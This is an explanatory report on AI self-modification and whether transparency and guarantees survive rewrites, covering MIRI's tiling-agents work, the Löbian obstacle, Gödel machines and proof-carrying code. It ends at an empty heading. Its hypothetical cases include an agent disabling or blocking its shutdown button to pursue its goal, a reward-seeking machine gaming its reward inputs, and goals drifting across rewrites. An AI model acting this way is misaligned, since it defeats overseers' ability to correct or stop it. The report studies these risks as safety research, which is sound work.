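# Self-modification and whether an agent's transparency survives its own rewrites

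## What it means for a transparent agent to rewrite itself

Self-modification is a program's ability to change its own code. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly concerns agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent can modify itself by editing its own code or by writing a new program to take over its work. What people knew about the old program may not be true of the new one. This matters most when people knew a lot about the old program because they had written it, could read it, and had perhaps proved something about its behavior. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, began studying this case in the early 2010s, and much of the theory grew out of its work.

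### Designed and trained agents

A designed agent is one whose programmers wrote its reasoning and goal as source code, including how it represents facts, what counts as success and what rule it uses to pick an action. For a trained agent, people write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers (weights) inside a neural network until its outputs score well. Whatever skills and aims the finished system has are somewhere in those weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, observes that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared building these models to growing a tomato, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works. The online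 *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, likewise describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted".

Many current agents combine a trained network, which does the reasoning, with ordinary program code, called the scaffold, which passes the network tasks and carries out its commands. People can read the scaffold much more easily than the network.

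Suppose a program of a few hundred lines controls a lift. An engineer who reads its source code can find the line that defines the goal (say, the shortest average wait for passengers), see which measurements affect each decision, and trace every path by which the program can switch on the motor. If every path includes a test that the doors are shut, the engineer can conclude that the program never starts the motor while the sensor reports open doors, whatever buttons people press. A thousand test rides could not establish that, because other rides could go differently. But the engineer cannot learn from the code whether the door sensor works, or where the lift will be at 8:15 tomorrow, which depends on the passengers.

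Engineers can do this kind of reading mathematically through formal verification, which means proving that a system behaves correctly according to a written specification. The result is a guarantee, meaning a statement about behaviour backed by a proof. A weaker kind of guarantee allows a stated probability of error. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed the practice in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Formal verification is best known for its use in hardware, especially since a flaw in a processor's division unit cost Intel $500 million, but engineers have also verified all or part of flight control systems, pacemakers, compilers and operating system kernels.

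In the same post, Muehlhauser acknowledges the limits of such proofs. He quotes a 1993 paper by John Fox, who warned that a proof's value depends on how well the specifier can foresee the conditions of use, and that hardware faults, user errors and mismatched software versions can make a program fail even if it has been proved correct. The work is also expensive. Engineers applied formal methods to about a tenth of CICS, a transaction-processing system that people often cite as a major application of them.

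### Transparency and its limits

An agent is transparent if people can inspect it and understand how and why it acts. Muehlhauser compared the transparency of several families of AI methods, but presented the comparison as "one common view" rather than his own conclusion.

On that view, logic-based systems are the most transparent. Their knowledge and rules of reasoning consist of written statements, usually coded by hand, and the axioms of the logic give each statement a precise meaning. Neural networks are much less transparent because their behaviour is spread across weights, and inspecting those weights explains very little. Some learning methods, such as decision trees and Bayesian networks, fall in between. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate programs and keep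 the ones that score well, also tend to give opaque results because the evolved programs are often long, with useless parts attached to the working core. This matters for self-modification because a hand-written agent could still improve itself by trial and error and end up with such code.

On the common view, the most powerful methods tend to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser raised doubts about the whole ranking, most importantly about whether it holds for large systems. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether the same would be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. One can at least query the Bayesian network for what it "believes" about something, which the rules may not allow. A footnote adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes is not necessarily clearer than a large neural network if its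 nodes match no concept that people find intuitive. These remarks suggest that 100,000 hand-written rules may be no more readable than a large neural network, but Muehlhauser left the question open and had no measurements to settle it. He also wondered how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the quality of the interface through which people look at it.

So access to the source code is not enough for transparency. Somebody has to be able to take it in.

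Researchers studying trained networks have met the same difficulty. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that tools for examining a network's internal mechanisms produce far more than anyone can read. Anthropic's J-Lens produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself outputs, and sparse autoencoders find millions of features. Two leading research groups have meanwhile scaled back their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards safety uses within 6 to 18 months. A small designed agent is therefore still the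 clearest case in which people can start with transparency and ask whether it lasts.

### Rewriting as building a successor

An agent could edit its own program file and restart. It could also copy the edited program to a second computer, give that computer control of everything it controlled itself, and switch itself off. These are equivalent for most purposes, because in both cases the old code stops and the new code decides what happens next. Either way, the agent first has to consider whether running the new code will serve its goal. Theorists therefore treat self-modification as a case of building a successor, which means any agent built by another agent, including the later version of one that rewrites itself.

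In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver notes that the same issues arise when an agent delegates to a second agent and when a machine considers changing its source code. He explains that both are harder than an ordinary decision because the agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make, rather than just have grounds for thinking that a single action is acceptable.

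*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) covers the single-agent and two-agent cases in one framework. It divides an agent's life into "agent-moments", each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity and a definite list of possible modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones, so that the properties repeat over time as tiles repeat across a plane. The formalism also shows why a rewrite is a kind of action. A robot that alters its own circuits with a soldering iron is settling its own later conduct. The paper defines a counterpart to this robot that only pretends to use the iron, in a way no observer could detect, and then behaves just as the altered robot would have.

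Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out two requirements for such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), the paper that started this line of research. Their naturalistic principle is that an agent should judge changes to itself by the same rule as any other action. Their Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact thoughts and actions. An agent would gain little by building a successor whose every move it could work out beforehand. The agent has to rely on general facts instead, such as that the successor acts only when it has found a proof of a certain kind.

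In practice, something has to accept or reject each proposed rewrite, and this report calls it a gate. The gate may be the agent's own reasoning, a separate proof checker, a set of tests or a human reviewer.

### What a rewrite can preserve or destroy

People who worry about self-modification may fear any of three losses, which are easy to confuse. After a rewrite, people may no longer understand the agent, a guarantee about it may no longer hold, or the agent may pursue a different goal. Each can happen without the other two, as the lift shows. Before any rewrite, the lift's engineers can read its program, they have a proof that it never starts the motor while the sensor reports open doors, and the lift aims for the shortest average wait.

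Suppose first that the program replaces itself with a faster version, made up of 100,000 unlabelled table entries, and supplies a proof about the doors that a simple checker accepts. The new version keeps the guarantee about the doors and still aims at short waits, but it is not transparent, because engineers can no longer say why the lift waits at the sixth floor every morning.

In another rewrite, the program replaces the lift's door routine with a shorter one. The engineers can follow every line of the new code, and the program's goal is unchanged. But the old proof covered only the old routine, and nobody has proved anything about the new one. Even if the lift is perfectly safe, the engineers have lost their guarantee, because it depended on the proof rather than on how the lift behaves.

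Or the program might change only its goal, by rewriting a single line so that it minimises electricity use instead of waiting time. Anyone can read the new line, and the proof about the doors still holds because it didn't depend on waiting time.

How independent the three are depends on what the guarantee covers. If the engineers had proved that every later version would aim at short waits, a change of goal would have contradicted the proof. MIRI's researchers most wanted guarantees of that kind, which are much harder to get than a proof about doors.

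### Theories, proofs and the box symbol

Proving something about a successor requires a formal theory, which consists of a language with an exact grammar, starting assumptions (axioms), and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A short program can check a proof line by line, but finding one may be very hard.

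The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe counting up by one, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for a number, also holds for the next.

This modest theory can also express facts about proofs, including its own. Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, and we can give each string a code number, much as a computer does when it stores text. "There is a proof of X" then becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. Logicians write this claim as □X and read it as "X is provable".

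The statement □X means that X is provable, which is different from X itself. If X is "2 + 6 = 8", then X is about three numbers, while □X is about the existence of a proof, a list of symbols that ends in "2 + 6 = 8". A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, so in a sound theory □X implies X. Consistency is a weaker property, and requires only that the theory never proves both a statement and its negation. Soundness can be written as a collection of claims of the form □X → X, one for every statement X, called the soundness schema. Most mathematicians believe every instance of the schema for Peano arithmetic, but Löb's theorem (1955) severely limits which instances Peano arithmetic can itself prove.

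### The register example

The following example uses all of these notions. Suppose an agent controls two registers (memory cells that each hold a number), both starting at 0. Its task is to set them to numbers with sum 8 and product 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays nothing, and any other setting costs $1,000.

The answer is 2 and 6, since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. The pair 3 and 5 has the right sum, but its product is 15, so it would lose $1,000. Guessing is a poor idea with these stakes, because a guess that succeeds with probability p earns 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only if p exceeds about 98 per cent. A cautious designer might therefore have the agent write a pair of numbers into the registers only after finding a proof in Peano arithmetic that the pair meets both conditions. There is a short proof for 2 and 6, but none for 3 and 5 if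 Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent doesn't write that pair.

Suppose the agent now builds a successor to do the job. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory, and the first agent can read its code. By the Vingean principle, the first agent should not have to solve the puzzle beforehand. It easily could here, but the puzzle represents problems that only the successor can solve. From the code alone, the first agent can establish that if the successor writes a pair of numbers, then a proof exists that the pair is correct. Let X be the statement that the pair is correct. The first agent then has □X (X is provable), but it needs X to approve the successor.

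## Why MIRI's research assumed a designed agent

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky studied designed agents at MIRI because they doubted that any other kind could safely rewrite itself many times. But MIRI's staff did not expect the first human-level AI to be a designed agent. In the edited transcript of an October 2013 strategy meeting (MIRI, 2014), Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route would be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The case for designed agents was about what people ought to build, so the later success of trained networks does not refute it, though it does make the research harder to apply.

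### From Good to the 2013 programme

The worry goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013) quotes a 1959 passage in which Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. Good thought it important to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he called this process an "intelligence explosion". People would design only the first machine, so any property they wanted in the last one would have to survive every redesign.

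Yudkowsky made this into a design problem. In writings from about 2001, he called the first program in the chain a "seed AI", a program built to understand and improve its own code. He later debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether such improvement would be sudden and local or gradual and spread across the economy. MIRI published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

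Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" explains why he ruled out the obvious methods, neural networks and evolutionary methods. He wanted an AI that could improve itself repeatedly while preserving its goal precisely, and he thought neither method could produce one. Neural networks are opaque, and their inventors had not been thinking about this problem. Evolutionary methods produce code that does the job under the test conditions but may do something else as well.

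The mathematical work followed a few years later. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the research and then refined it at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the announcement of the draft paper. Muehlhauser moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because he expected that nobody else would do that research.

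### Why rewriting is riskier than learning

Three outsiders came to the October meeting to challenge this programme. MIRI's summary of the disagreements lists them as Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded Anthropic.

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing learning from self-modification. When a program learns to recognise a new face, it changes some stored numbers within limits that its learning algorithm sets. But a program that rewrites its own decision-making can change anything, including how it will judge the next rewrite, so he called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure".

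The agent could still include parts that people had not written by hand. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might train by statistical methods, without anyone understanding its internal workings. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include one, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He also allowed for an untrusted component that only suggested proofs. He was nervous about parts that produced policies directly, and most of all about policies for self-modification. He wanted people to design the overall architecture and the core that controls rewriting. He was "much gloomier" about starting with an agent built of arbitrary parts and trying to add such a core afterwards.

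He also argued that errors in an AI's beliefs show up in failed predictions, while errors in its values do not. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit, and the AI starts to revise its beliefs in the wrong direction whenever it sees evidence. Its predictions fail, and it soon stops working or its healthy parts detect the fault. But if something alters a tenth of its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them), nothing in the other nine tenths marks the change as a mistake. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality doesn't bite back". In the lift from the first section, the floor sensors will contradict the program if it confuses the sixth floor with the seventh. But if the program has switched from aiming for short waits to aiming for low electricity use, every meter reading will confirm that it is doing well by its new goal.

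Steinhardt doubted that values were so different from beliefs. An AI might infer its goal from evidence about what people want, and its view of the goal would then be open to the same errors and corrections as any other belief. Yudkowsky answered that somebody would have to explicitly program the link between that evidence and the goal, because an AI that maximises paperclips does not learn from experience to maximise something else. His answer seems right for a goal stored as a fixed rule, but weaker for an agent designed to update its goal from human feedback, since people can then correct the goal if they notice the error and the agent still responds to their feedback.

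### Why passing tests may not be enough

People usually test a system to find out whether they have made a mistake. Yudkowsky accepted the statistical guarantees that tests provide, but only for the conditions sampled. If 1,000 balls drawn at random from a barrel were all sound, he would trust the next draw from that barrel too. But 10,000 trials in simulation don't provide the same guarantee for a trial in the real world, because the conditions are different, and a large gain in intelligence changes them much more.

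Yudkowsky's example was an AI that aims at smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it passes every test for producing happiness. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible, since an AI with such a brittle grasp of the world would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI "totally understood the difference" between a smile and happiness, and that its goal had been smiles all along. The programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew only its behaviour. He wanted transparency mainly so that people could read the AI's goal and see that it was smiles before the AI was powerful enough to act on the difference.

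Yudkowsky expected 10 per cent of the effort to go into getting the "meta-utility function" right, the rule by which an AI works out what its goal should be. He expected the other 90 per cent to go into building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working throughout self-improvement. These were guesses about a project nobody had attempted, but they explain why MIRI worked so much on self-modification before anybody knew what goal to give an AI.

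### How small risks add up

Suppose each rewrite has a probability p of corrupting the goal, independently of the others. The chance that n rewrites all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 per cent, the risk of at least one error is about 1 per cent after ten rewrites, 9.5 per cent after a hundred, and 63 per cent after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). After 10,000, an error is practically certain. A gate that is right 999 times in 1,000 would be excellent for most purposes, but it is too unreliable for an agent that rewrites itself this many times.

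Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who attended MIRI's workshops, had run the calculation in the other direction that August, in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). She imagined billions of rewrites and asked how small the risk of each must be to give a 99 per cent chance that the goals survive them all. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough, since over a billion rewrites that adds up to about 1 per cent. No experiment could establish a risk that small, because it would take hundreds of billions of trials, and they would have to show how an early rewrite turns out after the AI has become superintelligent and spread beyond the Earth.

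Yudkowsky proposed keeping the errors from being independent. Suppose every rewrite must pass the same check, and the check makes no mistakes if its design is sound. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the design is unsound, the risk is 0.1 per cent after one rewrite and still 0.1 per cent after a billion. He hoped for an agent that reasons about the world in probabilities but has at its core "something that always works, because it is like theorem-proving". People would prove theorems about the agent's reasoning, which they can describe exactly, and use probability only for the outside world. Proof appealed to him because one argument can cover every rewrite of a certain kind, so people risk being wrong only once.

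The arithmetic is correct, but the cumulative risk depends on the number of rewrites, and Fallenstein gave no derivation for "billions". An agent that made ten carefully reviewed changes to its core and left everything else to ordinary learning would face much less risk. The formula also treats every error as permanent. If people or the agent itself can detect a corrupted goal and restore an earlier version, the risks no longer simply accumulate. The argument therefore depends on Yudkowsky's claim that nothing in the world corrects an error in values.

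### Steinhardt's and Amodei's objections

Steinhardt thought statistics could handle long chains too. In a remark Muehlhauser put to Fallenstein, Steinhardt said his first tool would be a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Such a process can be random at every step and still have only a small chance of ever going wrong. A gambler who enters a fair casino with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, however long they play. Likewise, if one could score how close an agent is to disaster and show that no rewrite raises the expected score, the total risk would stay bounded over any number of rewrites.

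Fallenstein accepted this as a more flexible version of her own sum, since it permits slightly larger risks at some steps. But someone still has to show that a given rewrite does not raise the expected danger, which means predicting how an unfamiliar and perhaps much cleverer program will behave. The martingale is only a way to combine such judgements, and Fallenstein knew of no method except formal proof that could make them with enough confidence.

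At the October meeting, according to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt argued more broadly against relying on proof. He said that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine tests, proofs and spare hardware because failure is so expensive. Steinhardt replied that Mars is an easy case, because "there's not that much stuff" in space and the designers can rely on a very restricted environment. He argued that the more complicated the setting is, the less one should depend on theorem-proving. Yudkowsky agreed that present-day formal logic fits the outside world badly, but he did not believe that testing could give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence. He added that anyone who could reach 90 per cent should be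 able to reach 99.99999 per cent.

Muehlhauser had pressed Fallenstein on how badly formal verification scales. She expected future AIs to do the laborious work themselves. People find it hard to turn their sense of why a program works into a proof, but designers could build an AI whose intuitions about code were already close to formal proofs. It could then prove theorems about all its own parts, though only modest ones, such as that its image-processing routine always finishes within a certain number of steps. This is a separate argument for a designed agent, but no such AI existed in 2013, so it was still a hope.

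The two sides also disagreed about when to add safety. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety. Karnofsky thought many of the hardest problems would be easier to solve with more advanced AI tools. Amodei suspected that safety and competence go together, so that badly built systems would mostly fail before they could do serious harm. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an unsafe one can work too. He also feared that better tools might arrive too late to be used.

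Amodei eventually concluded that the debate centred on how difficult transparency would be. He and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Yudkowsky said that if the whole problem turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easy. He predicted that people would keep looking for effective algorithms first and trying to understand them second, and would use them even if understanding proved hard. This prediction has held up, since trained networks now dominate and researchers still understand them only in part. But Yudkowsky seemed to think at the time that neural networks had fallen out of favour. He asked, "They're still there but they lost, right?", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

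### A shutdown button as a test case

Near the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky proposed the concrete problem of designing an agent that keeps its shutdown button through every self-modification. Steinhardt thought part of this was easy, because one can wrap any algorithm in code that stops it whenever a certain input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that the button would then be part of the machine the mind runs on, and that an agent with a goal would build a new machine without the button. For example, an agent that wants the tallest possible stack of red blocks will get a shorter stack if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to remove the button.

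Steinhardt then suggested having the agent maximise its goal subject to the rule that the button must always work. Yudkowsky replied that the agent could obey this rule and still put a hand in front of the button. They did not solve the problem, and Steinhardt thought it depended on more basic questions about how an agent represents its own place in the world. But the exchange shows what Yudkowsky meant by building in safety from the start. Designers can prove that the first version of an agent stops when told to, but if its goal gives it a reason to drop that property, the guarantee may not hold after the first rewrite.

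### Could careful informal reasoning do the job?

Steinhardt and Fallenstein continued the argument in the comments under *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt said that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without running into problems with Löb's theorem, and asked why an AI should be different. The researcher Paul Christiano answered that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", whether or not people manage it in practice.

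Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself, while keeping its values. She expected it to end up broken or with very different values, unless it thought hard about how much confidence each change requires and gave up on making a billion of them. The only way she knew for a person to reach that confidence for most of the changes was to use formally verified proofs.

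Steinhardt preferred to start from a program. Suppose the program has a routine for choosing actions, which it may replace only after proving that the new routine will do better from some point onwards. No method can determine whether this is true for every possible routine. But the program picks the candidates, so it can consider only routines that are easy to check, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and tracing which group can lead to which. Engineers had already verified fairly complex systems this way.

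Fallenstein saw a rule that accepts only proven changes as the starting point of MIRI's work. The people who build the first AI cannot study the millionth, because its designer will be far cleverer than they are. They can only argue that it must be safe because its predecessor builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. The first AI needs the same argument about its own successors, and the argument assumes that whatever a successor proves is true. This is the step from □X to X at which the register example stopped.

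Steinhardt and Fallenstein did identify where they disagreed, which was over whether some kind of reasoning is closer to human thought than to logic, is not subject to Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt confirmed, with some hedging, that he thought there probably was. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely. Neither had much evidence, since nobody has made a billion changes to a mind. Steinhardt's complaint that MIRI lacked realistic examples was fair, and Fallenstein conceded that she could offer only toy models. But his own examples were programs whose behaviour engineers could analyse in detail, so they did not address her point about successors that nobody can analyse.

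### What the 2013 paper did not claim

In *Tiling Agents*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a simple, unrealistic agent because it lets them state exactly what goes wrong. They do not say that limits like those Kurt Gödel found in formal theories will block AI, or that their formalism would suit a real AI. Even so, readers often took the paper as a prediction that real AIs would run into the Löbian obstacle.

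Yudkowsky was even blunter at the October meeting. He thought it "entirely possible" that a real theory of AI would take an approach in which the obstacle never arises, and when Steinhardt suggested that MIRI might be wrong about what matters, he said it was "probable in the first place" that the obstacle was irrelevant. He valued the obstacle because it was precise enough for other people to work on, while most of the problems that worried him were still too vague. Steinhardt said he had heard this several times and had always taken it to mean that the obstacle was minor.

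The fact that real AIs do not reason by formal proof is therefore a poor objection to MIRI's work. A better objection is that a precise problem may teach us little about the vague one it stands for. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein admitted that the work was a gamble. She hoped for "insights that lead to insights", and wanted to start early because waiting to see how advanced AI would work might leave too little time.

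### How MIRI later judged its work

MIRI stayed interested in designed agents for several years. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant divided MIRI's alignment research into five categories, starting with how an agent can model a world that includes the agent itself. That autumn, MIRI still listed a tiling agents paper by Soares as forthcoming, and described several other recent results as small by comparison.

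By then, MIRI had put much of its effort into separate research begun in 2017. MIRI's *November 2018 newsletter* (2018) introduced Soares's account of this work, which explained its aim of "deconfusion" and the decision to keep new results private by default. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes the aims, which included new foundations for optimisation and finding parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition". Soares said he was most excited by the search for practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. This search was a more practical form of the old hope for a designed agent.

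In the same 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, in which he still had some hope. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. He was judging the work begun in 2017, not the tiling papers, which had produced theorems. Because MIRI kept most of the later work private, outsiders cannot easily tell which of his explanations is right.

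In 2013 Yudkowsky still hoped to design something better, but MIRI's leaders have since lost confidence that any technical solution will arrive in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares took the same view in their 2025 book, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

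## The view that a proof before every rewrite is enough

Ten years before the tiling paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent that does what Yudkowsky hoped for. His report *Gödel Machines* (2003, revised until 2006) sets out a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Later proposals also require a proof, but a small program that the agent cannot change does the checking. In both versions, people can accept a new program without understanding or testing it, as long as the proof covers the right thing.

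### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computer's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, which deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs that the machine would do better with different code. "Better" refers to a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = expected value of r(now) + … + r(T),

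where r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step.

The proof searcher derives theorems from axioms that the designers put into the initial code. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory (for example, the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps). Reward axioms set the penalties for computing and acting, and define which inputs count as reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. Environment axioms state what the designers know about the outside world, which may be very little. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory, including the initial code itself. The code can include a description of itself without circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can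 contain the means to print its own code.

The searcher does not list all possible proofs in order of length. It tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives more running time to those it considers more probable, which at the start means the shorter ones. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory currently contains, so they cannot write an invalid step. They can also propose a piece of replacement code. The machine runs this code only if the proof ends in a theorem of the form

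u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

Time t is slightly in the future, so the machine can finish checking before it has to switch. After the switch, the new code may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may replace the problem solver, the axioms and even the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber argues that any rewrite the machine accepts is "globally optimal", because the theorem compares it with continuing to search, including every rewrite the present searcher would find later. Suppose rewrite A would bring the machine's expected reward to 120, but the searcher would soon find a rewrite B that brings it to 145 even after the delay. The theorem for A would then require 120 to be greater than 145, which is false, so a machine that proves only truths will keep searching. But the comparison covers only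 what this searcher would find, so if it would never find B, the machine can adopt A, and A is still "optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense.

He uses the same reasoning to answer people who ask what stops the second or tenth rewrite from being destructive. The value of switching depends on everything the new code will later do, including its own rewrites, so a proof about the first rewrite already accounts for the later ones. This is correct if the machine can find such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle makes that doubtful when the new code will itself act on proofs in an equally strong theory.

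### What the designers can still rely on

At the start, the designers can read the axioms, the utility function and all the code. After many rewrites, they may be unable to read any of it, because the theorem compares only expected rewards. If an unreadable program has a slightly higher expected reward than a readable one, the machine will switch to it. The designers could include readability in the utility function, but they would first have to define it formally.

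Schmidhuber accepts that the machine may delete its own proof searcher to save time in a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. He expects this to be unusual, and thinks most rewrites will only speed up parts of the search. But after such a deletion, the designers' guarantee depends entirely on the last proof the machine found.

The goal is better protected. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one, so it cannot adopt a "bogus" function that gives huge rewards for nothing. This protection does not help if the designers chose the wrong function. A machine that gets reward whenever two input bits are 1 has reason to look for the easiest way to make the outside world send those bits, whatever work the designers intended. If it finds one, the proof that it should switch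 to that method will be valid.

The guarantee also requires true axioms. Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent, which is too weak. Axioms that describe the processor wrongly can be consistent and still lead to a false theorem about which program is better. The processor also has to work as described. Schmidhuber concedes that all physical hardware makes errors, and that a realistic machine would prove only that a rewrite is better with a certain probability. That brings back some of the risk that Yudkowsky wanted to remove by using proof.

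### Useful rewrites without a findable proof

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Some improvements have no proof from its axioms, and others have proofs too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that "humans cannot do much either" when no proof exists. He adds that the machine doesn't have to calculate the value of a rewrite, only show that it is greater than the value of the alternative. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

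His second point is good, but his first is not, because people routinely adopt new programs without proof that they are better. They try them out and keep the ones that work. A machine that requires proof gives up all of these improvements in return for its guarantee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that any automatic gate that rejects every non-improvement must also miss some improvements.

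In practice, the time the search takes matters more than these theoretical limits. Schmidhuber shows that his searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 possible ones, there are about 10³⁴ programs of the same length, and the search may take roughly that many times as long as running the right one. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after the slow searcher has found a proof that it should. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementation existed yet and that one would probably need carefully chosen axioms. Most self-rewriting programs built since then use tests instead of proofs.

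### Taking the checker out of the agent's hands

George Necula developed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. The receiver doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program or know how they found the proof. The early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never treats one type of data as another.

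In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed using this method to control AI more capable than people. They divide the work into discovering the necessary knowledge and algorithms, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. AI would do most of this, but people would stay in charge of the specification, and the AI could write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". The checker can be very small. One for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, has about 300 lines of Python. Special hardware would run only programs with a valid proof, so if an agent rewrote itself, each new version would have to pass the same checker.

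This gate requires less than Schmidhuber's. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is an improvement, whereas a proof-carrying program only has to be proved to obey the rules. In the lift example, someone would have to prove that the new program obeys the rule about the doors, but not that it shortens the average wait. A useful rewrite can therefore pass even when nobody can prove it is useful, but a harmful one can also pass if the rules don't cover the harm it does.

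Tegmark and Omohundro think people need to understand only the specification and the checker. They do not expect people to understand the programs or the proofs, so the readable part of the system no longer includes the agent. However, they expect deployed programs to be mostly conventional code, because neural networks seem too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then convert what the network had learned into code. This conversion is one of the most speculative parts of the plan, given how little researchers understand of large networks.

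They also argue that proof is the only safe path. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, somebody can violate it. This is true of a fully described finite machine, because a property that holds could in principle be proved by checking every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so a property may hold without anyone ever finding a proof. The lack of a known proof is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a flaw exists.

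### Guaranteed safe AI

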